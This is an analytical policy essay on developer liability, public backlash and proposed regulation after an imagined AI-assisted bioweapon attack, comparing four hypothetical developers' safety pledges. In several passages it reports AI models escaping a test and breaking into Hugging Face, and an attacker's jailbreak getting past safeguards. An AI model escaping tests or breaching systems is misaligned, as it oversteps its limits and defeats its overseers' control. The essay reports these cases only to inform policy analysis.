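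Developers may also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. The widow suing over the Florida State shooting disputes this (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In May 2025 a federal judge refused to accept the argument as grounds for dismissing a suit over a teenager's suicide (ABC7 News, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025). In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. No major developer would concede that. Victims of Developer B could avoid much of this dispute by suing over the missing classifier instead of the chatbot's words.

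### What the victims could recover

Injured people can seek medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. Bereaved families can seek lost financial support and compensation for losing the person's care and companionship. Survivors and the estates of the dead can sometimes also win punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The estate in the Connecticut son's case is seeking them, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Consciously disregarding people's safety can be enough to show malice, but a company generally pays only if its senior managers were involved.

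Much of the attack's $700 million cost might be unrecoverable. In 2019, California's highest court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for income they lost after a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Courts have also often refused to let governments recover the ordinary costs of an emergency response.

The attacker's share of the blame would further reduce what B owes. Suppose the victims' financial losses come to $120 million and their other losses, such as pain and bereavement, to $200 million. A jury assigns 25% of the fault to B and 75% to the attacker, who has no money. Under California's usual rules for negligence, B might have to pay all $120 million of the financial losses but only 25% of the other losses, or $50 million, for a total of $170 million. If the jury divided the fault as in the World Trade Center case, B would owe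 $256 million.

| Developer | Victims' best argument | Developer's best defense | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its safeguards were too weak for a danger it had described | It took reasonable care and has the records to prove it | Unlikely |
| B | It switched off a protection it had called necessary | The classifier would not have stopped the attack | Possible if senior managers knew |
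| C | Competitors had recognized the danger and guarded against it | The law set no clear standard of care, and the attack was the criminal's fault | Possible if it ignored its own alarming tests |
| D | It dropped an outside review that would have found the flaw | The review was never necessary, or would have changed nothing | Possible if it dropped the review to hide a known flaw |

C avoids claims based on a broken undertaking or a false assurance, but the victims' strongest claims do not need either. C would also have to defend its conduct with whatever private records it kept. If those records showed careful testing and good safeguards, C could do as well as A, since negligence law does not require a company to publicize its precautions.

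D's revised policy would protect it less against the victims than against the attorney general. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but a jury in a negligence case can still ask whether the old precaution was reasonable and why D abandoned it. The victims would then have to show what the missing review would have found. If outside experts later found the attacker's jailbreak within a day of looking, D would struggle to argue that a review would have made no difference.

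## Judging how the public would react to a failed promise

The public would start judging a developer within hours, whereas a jury would hear weeks of evidence before deciding whether the developer had been careful. The public's reaction would affect how many customers left and how hard politicians pushed for new rules. Researchers have two competing ideas about whether an earlier promise would help. One is that a good record works like insurance, because people give a responsible company the benefit of the doubt. The other is that a promise raises expectations, so people see a failure as hypocrisy and blame the company more than one that had made no promise.

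### A good record as insurance

Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, summed up the insurance theory as "good deeds earn chits". In this theory, a company earns goodwill by giving to charity, and people then punish it less if it later causes harm.

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested the theory in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, using share prices after 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Companies got some protection from social responsibility activities aimed at society at large, but none from those aimed at their trading partners. Biological safeguards are hard to place in this scheme because they protect strangers but are also part of the product the developer sells.

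Flammer (2013) found a similar pattern in environmental news. When the press reported that a company had harmed the environment, its share price fell less if it had a strong environmental record. But investors' reactions also grew harsher over the decades, as pressure on companies to behave responsibly increased. If expectations of AI developers rise in the same way, reactions to a failure will grow harsher each year, whatever the developer's record.

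The protection is also incomplete. Krüger (2012), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, found that investors reacted strongly negatively to bad news about a company's social responsibility and slightly negatively to good news. The study covered 2,116 events, and the median loss after a negative one was about $76 million, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Minor and Morgan, in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, also called the protection partial. They compared two makers of medical stents as an illustration, but described the comparison as "by no means definitive".

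Share prices are an indirect measure of blame, because investors also care about fines, lawsuits and lost sales. These studies also looked mostly at what companies had done rather than what they had promised. A developer that had spent years paying for disease surveillance would have a record of the kind Godfrey and colleagues studied, but one that had only published a safety framework would not.

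### A promise as a false signal

In a 2009 experiment, the marketing researchers Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz had people read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Readers thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. A developer's declared safeguards always come before the incident, which is the order that made the company seem more hypocritical.

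*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, reports a series of online studies of individuals, the first with 619 participants. They found that people take someone who condemns bad behavior to be good, and that condemning it is more convincing than saying "I don't do that". If the person turns out to do it anyway, the condemnation looks like a false signal. In one study, participants thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did so after simply denying it.

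A developer that says it runs a classifier is making a direct claim. One that also criticizes its competitors for carelessness is more like the character in Jordan's study who condemned downloading. Jordan's results suggest that people would judge the second developer more harshly if they learned its classifier was not running.

Admitting a fault in advance greatly reduced how harshly participants judged hypocrites. *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Anthropic's 2025 warning that its protections would not be perfect is a similar admission. Such a warning would help a company whose classifier missed something, but it would do little for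 one that had left its classifier off, because the warning didn't cover that.

Experiments by Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin (2010) help to explain how both theories could be right. Their participants excused a blatant wrong more readily if the wrongdoer had done good in a different area. They were more lenient toward a sexual harasser who had campaigned against teenage drug use, for example, but not toward one who had campaigned against sexual harassment. When it was unclear whether the person had done anything wrong, good deeds in either area helped. By this logic, a developer's biosecurity work would bring it some leniency while the facts were uncertain, but not once investigators found that the company had switched off its own biological filter. Flammer's results fit less well, since a good environmental record did soften the reaction to environmental harm, though the people reacting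 were investors, not the general public.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) found that people chose harsher punishments for a harmful act that betrayed a duty or promise to protect than for an identical act that did not. Their examples included air bags that explode and injure the driver. People might feel less betrayed by a missing classifier, even a promised one, because the attacker directly causes the harm. None of these experiments involved an AI company.

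### Promises that were broken and promises that fell short

Ordinary people may not distinguish, as lawyers can, between a company that broke its word and one that kept it and failed anyway. In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs found that the impression of hypocrisy can start in two ways, with deception or with mere inconsistency, so a company can look hypocritical without having lied.

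The six studies in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* compared companies whose results fell short with companies whose actions suggested they had never meant what they said. People saw hypocrisy in both cases, and it led to harsh social media posts and moral condemnation. Developer A could face the same reaction even though its safeguards ran as described, because many people would remember its promise to run certain controls as "we stop terrorists", and its results fell short of that.

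People would also judge A more harshly because they knew how things turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rated identical medical decisions as worse when the patient had fared badly. Releasing a model with an imperfect filter might have seemed reasonable in January and reckless after 9 deaths in June, even though the deaths didn't change what the company knew in January.

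A developer that says nothing about its safeguards can still be accused of hypocrisy. *Timely hypocrisy*, by Christensen et al., describes how the word once referred to people who condemned others for what they did themselves. Critics now apply it to almost any inconsistency among an organization's activities, even when the organization has not preached about anything. Developer C could face the accusation for advertising its chatbot as helpful and trustworthy.

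### Reactions to the near misses of 2026

Two biological near misses in 2026 can be roughly compared, because journalists revealed one and the developer itself disclosed the other. On July 25 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had answered some of the hundreds of people who asked it about biological weapons and poisons. On September 10 Anthropic published its own account of worrying biological research that scientists had done with Claude.

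The July headlines were about a failure. Pearl (2026) ended the headline of *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* with "and It Answered". The title of an AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident database was blunter: *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). But the coverage was not all hostile, and Pearl wrote in the subheading that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models.

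In September most headlines used Anthropic's own verb, "blocked", as in ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) and TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026). The word was not wrong, because the company had banned the accounts. But its biological safeguards had stopped the original requests in only one of the five cases, and had largely let the two toxin projects go ahead. Someone who read only the headlines would have overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

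The companies' replies differed in the same way. OpenAI, responding to someone else's story, told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and refers credible real-world threats to the police. Anthropic had made its own disclosure and could present it as a duty, saying it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse" of its services, as the Associated Press reported. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said no company had yet shared such evidence publicly.

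A developer that disputes the danger can draw criticism for it. When OpenAI and Anthropic questioned whether the chatbot answers that David Relman described would help an attacker, Wilkins wrote in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* that the two companies had "downplayed" expert opinion.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, gave Anthropic less credit than the headline writers did. He took the September report that the company had stopped misuse as a reason not to depend on companies, saying that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026).

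A month earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause AI development. His letter concerned AI-designed viruses and models that had escaped their developers' control, and did not mention the ChatGPT story. Sanders (2026) called the companies' conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and quoted one conditional promise from each. He declared that the time to keep them had come, but cited no evaluation under any company's framework. The Anthropic promise dated from 2023, and the company had completely rewritten its policy six months before the letter. A politician can quote the strongest version of a promise without establishing which version was in force, as an investigator would have to.

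These episodes are weak evidence about whether disclosing bad news helps. The July story was about members of the public who received dangerous answers, while the September report was about working scientists whom Anthropic did not accuse of meaning harm. The companies also started with different reputations. Anthropic's report came out at an unusual time, two days after one of its researchers resigned with a warning about the whole industry. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced that week's alarm to Anthropic insiders, and Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) connected lawmakers' calls for new rules to the researcher. That same week, senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

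Other cases from the same summer suggest that the reaction to a disclosure depends on whose misconduct the company reports. OpenAI itself announced in July that its models had escaped from a test. Within days two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the government order dangerous models shut down (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In August state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company about its "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". Anthropic also disclosed its own contractor lapse, and The Next Web reported in its headline that the company had run 133 million chats "with its bioweapon filters off". Companies may gain much less from reporting their own failures than from reporting what their users did wrong. That is a guess from a handful of cases, but if it is right, Developer B would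 have less to gain from disclosure, because all its bad news would be about itself.

Critics can also draw specific questions from a published framework. In a follow-up letter about the Hugging Face break-in, Greg Casar's office asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had made that decision and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. Developer C has no framework, so nobody could ask it these questions.

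Sometimes the reaction doesn't distinguish between companies at all. After the GAO got attack plans from four chatbots in its tests, Senator Maggie Hassan promised hearings on AI and said it was "a question of when -- not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack (Associated Press, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). Her warning was about the technology in general, so a company with better safeguards than its rivals would have got no credit.

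### Trust in AI companies before an attack

People's reactions would also depend on how far they had believed the companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a May 2025 survey of about 3,000 American adults by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier.

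Both polls predate the 2026 incidents, and neither measured whether people believed a particular safety promise. The second also covered businesses in general, most of which use AI without developing it. Still, the polls suggest that many Americans would be suspicious of a developer's assurances. If few people believed a promise, it would earn little goodwill, but its failure might also cause little sense of betrayal. The people who feel most betrayed could be the minority who chose a chatbot because they trusted its maker.

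### What the four developers could expect

The table sets out the reactions that seem most likely after the imagined attack.

| Developer | In the first days | After investigators publish their findings |
|---|---|---|
| A, whose safeguards ran as described | Much the same blame as B | Less blame, especially if it had admitted its safeguards' limits |
| B, whose safeguards did not | Much the same blame as A | The strongest charge of hypocrisy, and worse if managers knew |
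| C, which declared nothing | Anger that it had published no protections | Little talk of broken promises, but a charge of recklessness if it had done nothing |
| D, which weakened its promise | Critics quote the old promise | More blame if it hid the change or made it to save money |

The experiments best support the difference between B and C, because Jordan and colleagues compared hypocrites with people who had committed the same wrong but had said nothing. But B and C might not have committed the same wrong. If B had left one product unprotected and C had never protected anything, C's conduct would be worse, and people might care more about that than about B's broken promise. D could benefit from having announced its change plainly, as honest hypocrites benefited from admitting their faults, though Sanders's letter shows that an old promise can still matter after the policy that contained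 it is no longer in force.

Predicting the size of any of these effects would be unwise. Participants in Jordan's studies spent a few minutes judging strangers for things like music piracy. After a real attack, people would be frightened, the attacker would take much of the blame, and the coverage would last for months. The deaths could cause so much anger that nobody would care whether a classifier had been on. Repeated coverage could also make the failed promise matter more to the public, if people came to associate the whole disaster with one memorable fact, such as a queue of unopened alerts.

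Researchers could test part of this now by giving randomly assigned groups the same news story about the attack, changing only what the developer had promised and whether it had kept its word. They could also vary the number of deaths to see whether the gap between A and B shrinks as the death toll rises.

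## Turning a voluntary pledge into a legal duty

Lawmakers promised hearings in 2026 over chatbot attack plans that nobody had carried out, so they would face far more pressure to act after an attack that killed 9 people. They could make developers' existing pledges compulsory, or add outside checks and a power to block dangerous models. They could also regulate others an attacker depends on, or protect companies that meet an approved standard.

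### What happened after two earlier disasters

A disaster can quickly turn a voluntary practice into law. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published Recommended Practice 75 (API RP 75), a voluntary system for managing safety on offshore oil platforms. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Within six months, federal regulators had ordered every operator in federal waters to follow the whole practice.

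In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1986 Congress responded with a law that required American companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they stored and released but did not tell them how to run their plants. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association brought a new voluntary program, Responsible Care, to the United States and required its members to take part.

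The disclosure law let researchers check whether the voluntary program worked. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic releases of members and non-members, adjusting for plant size and type, and found that members were improving more slowly. At the time, the program had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that fell behind. The companies that joined may have differed in other ways, so the finding does not prove that membership slowed their improvement. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) compared statistically similar plants and estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

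The outcomes differed partly because the offshore regulators had a text ready and could impose it under their existing legal authority over drilling in federal waters. In 2009 they had proposed making four parts of API RP 75 compulsory. BP, which later operated the well that blew out, had objected that the voluntary programs were working very well. After the explosion, the regulators expanded their proposal to cover the whole document.

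The chemical industry had no comparable standard for a regulator to adopt, and the Bhopal disaster happened outside the United States. The US federal government did not issue compulsory rules for preventing major chemical accidents until 1992, after several domestic explosions, including one in Texas that killed 23 workers.

AI developers are between the two industries. They have published frameworks, and members of Congress have drafted a detailed bill, but no federal agency has clear authority to make the frameworks compulsory. The frameworks also differ between companies, whereas API RP 75 was a single document. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that lawmakers in a hurry will rely heavily on existing text.

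### Making the pledge compulsory as written

The quickest response is to require each company to do what it has already promised. California's SB 53 does this for the largest developers. The companies know their own systems, and they can hardly call their own promises unreasonable. Developer B's case best supports this approach, because B had promised a classifier and was not running it.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so B could owe up to $100 million if its classifier had been off for 100 days. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations.

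A voluntary document can make a poor law, however, because its writers did not choose their words with enforcement in mind. Industry standards for drilling often use the word "should". In October 2010 the offshore regulators announced that "should" now meant "must" in the standards they had adopted, but they later dropped that blanket instruction after companies objected. AI frameworks have the same problem. If a legislature turned OpenAI's expectation that it would "continuously improve" its safeguards into a duty, it would be unclear how much improvement was enough.

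This choice also does little to stop Developer C from publishing an almost empty framework, or Developer D from weakening its framework before an attack. To address this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of enactment. D could still cut back any promise that went beyond the minimum if it published a justification within 30 days.

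The FRONTIER Act would do less than its sponsors might want in two respects. Its ban on knowingly false statements applies to the reports that accompany new models. Separate penalties apply regardless of what the company knew. They cover false information in a company's registration and, for the largest developers, material misrepresentations in the reports they file after an outside assessment. If B described the classifier only in its model report, it would not violate the ban as long as its managers honestly believed the classifier was on, though it would still have failed to comply with its framework.

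The bill also uses SB 53's compute threshold, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it, so the regulator would have no power to extend coverage to such models.

### Adding outside checks and a power to block

Making A's pledge legally binding would have changed nothing, because A kept the pledge and the attacker still got past A's safeguards. Only someone with the authority to rule those safeguards too weak could have made a difference.

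The bill separates checking compliance from judging adequacy. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, with a report at least every six months. The auditor would therefore examine B's missing classifier, and the licensed organization A's weak safeguards.

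Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Assessors would propose their own methods, and the government would license those whose methods it found adequate. This helps when models change every few months, but it leaves the hardest work, developing those methods, to assessors who have not yet done it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of an OpenAI proposal, which described how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure risk.

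The bill's own test of adequacy shows how difficult that measurement would be. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore accept weaker safeguards on a popular chatbot than on an obscure one because more people benefit from the popular one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the catastrophic risk, either.

Assessors would also have unusual legal protection. Victims could sue a licensed assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. If an assessor had carelessly approved A's safeguards, the 9 bereaved families could not recover damages from that assessor. The government could revoke the assessor's license, which might be a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit but would not compensate anyone.

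Outside checks need to be enforceable. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejected a comparison between voluntary monitoring of Anthropic and bank supervision, arguing that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The FRONTIER Act would go beyond fines by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Its casualty and damage thresholds are the same as those in SB 53.

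The imagined attack fell short of those thresholds, so it would not by itself prove such a risk. The Secretary would have to show that the next attack could be larger, perhaps because the jailbreak still worked. The bill allows restrictions that depend on whether a particular safeguard is in place, so an order could be narrow. For example, the Secretary could tell B to keep its chatbot offline until the classifier was running again.

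Officials might use such a power against a company they dislike, or respond to a risk that turns out to be small by blocking a model that medical researchers rely on. Requiring written reasons, as the bill does for a final order, makes abuse easier to challenge but does not prevent it.

### Regulating another point in the chain

Lawmakers could put duties on the resellers that stand between a developer and its users, or on the suppliers of biological materials, since an attacker needs more than a chatbot. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI asked Congress in June to make DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

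A duty like this applies whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. This makes it particularly useful against the danger from Developer C, which might have no safeguards at all. But it stops only attacks that pass through the regulated point, and it gives Developer B no reason to tell the truth about its classifier.

AI companies also have an interest in Congress regulating another industry instead of theirs. But some DNA-synthesis companies signed the letter too, so the AI companies were not simply trying to shift the burden onto an unwilling industry. Lawmakers would still have to decide what to require of AI developers.

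### Granting a safe harbor

A safe harbor shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. For AI, a legislature might approve a standard for biological safeguards and bar negligence claims against any developer that followed it. An early version of California's SB 813 proposed a milder protection that would have let a developer use a certification in its defense against injury claims.

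Developer A's case is the best argument for a safe harbor. A did what it said it would, and if it can be sued as easily as B, it gets little reward for its care. A safe harbor could also persuade C to adopt safeguards that no law requires.

Congress has tried something like this for terrorism with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products or services the Department of Homeland Security has approved. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed dozens of people at a concert below. MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that the Act barred their claims because the department had certified the services of the company that provided security at the concert. The parties settled for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

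MGM's argument shows how broadly a company may try to interpret liability protection after a mass attack. A developer might claim protection because its cloud provider or an outside assessor had government approval. Lawmakers would need to specify whose approval counts and for which product.

Legislators would also have to decide who pays for the victims' losses, which came to $320 million in the earlier example. If a safe harbor barred all claims against A, the victims would bear the whole loss, because the attacker has no money. Legislators could avoid this by shielding A only from punitive damages, or by requiring protected companies to pay into a compensation fund.

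The conditions for legal protection matter as much as the amount of protection. If B only had to hold a certificate, it would stay protected even with its classifier switched off. It would lose that protection if the law instead required the approved safeguards to be running on the product the attacker used. D could drop its promise of outside review and still qualify if the approved standard did not require such a review. Companies would have little legal reason to do more than the standard required, and a standard written for this year's models could be too weak for next year's.

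### The companies' lobbying in 2026

In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, and it did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. In August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face without triggering any of SB 53's reporting rules. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

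Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI software company AI Squared, said the change could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newer ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had warned the governor a year earlier that young companies often could not afford such costs. Kimura accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary.

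Whether the charge is fair depends on whom the new rules would cover. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small startup would be unaffected unless legislators extended the new rules to it. The request also would not have addressed the imagined attack, in which a person asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because OpenAI defined the incidents as a model getting past someone else's security and exposing confidential information.

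On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release. It also backed four California bills, including one on screening for biological threats, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The same day, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman demanding documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

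A week later OpenAI endorsed the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act, three federal bills that it said would help stop AI from adding to the threat of biological weapons (Reuters, *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA*, 2026). Judging by their titles, at least two of these concern biological data more than developers' promises. At the same time, OpenAI announced its support for the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments, which would affect the company more directly. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

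In June, Anthropic asked for tough rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's June proposal | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government and industry set standards for them | The Commerce Department licenses those that assess the largest developers | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
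| Blocking a dangerous model | The government has legal authority to block or deter its release | The Commerce Secretary issues an order | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds of law, and stops states from suspending a model |

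Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft would require a judge deciding whether to block a model to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that it did not mention the harm from leaving the model available.

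Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control. He thought Anthropic was protecting itself after the executive branch targeted it. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved, but a court case could take too long if an attacker's jailbreak still worked.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the June ideas but left out some of what the company wanted (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). His reply does not explain why Anthropic circulated a bill without standards for evaluators after asking for them.

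In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law, including testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first move toward them.

By then the November elections had changed the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that Democratic leaders have called for AI legislation and could push it through, though the White House may not welcome it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a presidential veto to favor a lighter law.

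Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill will probably need Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But if both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. An attack could change these calculations within days, much as Deepwater Horizon did for the offshore regulators.

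### Would companies promise less?

The main objection to tougher penalties for broken promises is that they could lead companies to make fewer promises and publish vaguer frameworks. Suppose a specific promise about classifiers brings a company $5 million a year in business from universities, and each year there is a 10% chance that a classifier will be off somewhere for 100 days. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 a year and the promise is well worth making. If the fine is $1 million a day, the expected penalty could reach $10 million a year, and the company would do better to promise "appropriate safeguards".

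Companies change what they say when the legal risk changes. In 1995 Congress worried that lawsuits were discouraging companies from publishing forecasts, so it protected forecasts that came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that computer and drug companies issued more forecasts afterwards. The law did not protect false statements about present facts. An AI law could make the same distinction by treating a company that misses a goal for improving its classifier more leniently than one that wrongly says the classifier is running.

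Requiring minimum content would answer much of the objection, because a company could not escape the duty by choosing vague words. If every framework had to state which products a biological classifier covers and how quickly staff review its alerts, B's lawyers could not have advised leaving those details out. Companies might still stop at the minimum. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the daily fine only to the required content and leaving additional promises to ordinary consumer protection law, although this would make them cheaper to break.

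A second answer is to put developers that publish no safeguards at legal risk too. Negligence law already does this to some extent, since victims can sue C even though it made no promise. A legislature could go further by having courts presume that a developer with no published safeguards had none, unless it proved otherwise. C would then have to produce its private records to defend itself. This rule would be hard on a university laboratory that published a harmless model, so it would make sense only for models above a capability threshold.

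Lawmakers could also protect companies that report their own failures. The United States has done this in aviation since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. Such a rule should encourage reports like Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers had not covered contractors, because other companies could then check for the same mistake.

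B could have used this protection if it had found the disabled classifier and reported it before anyone was hurt. It should not qualify by confessing the day after the attack. Even a prompt report should not take away the victims' right to sue, since they had no say in whether B reported the problem in time.
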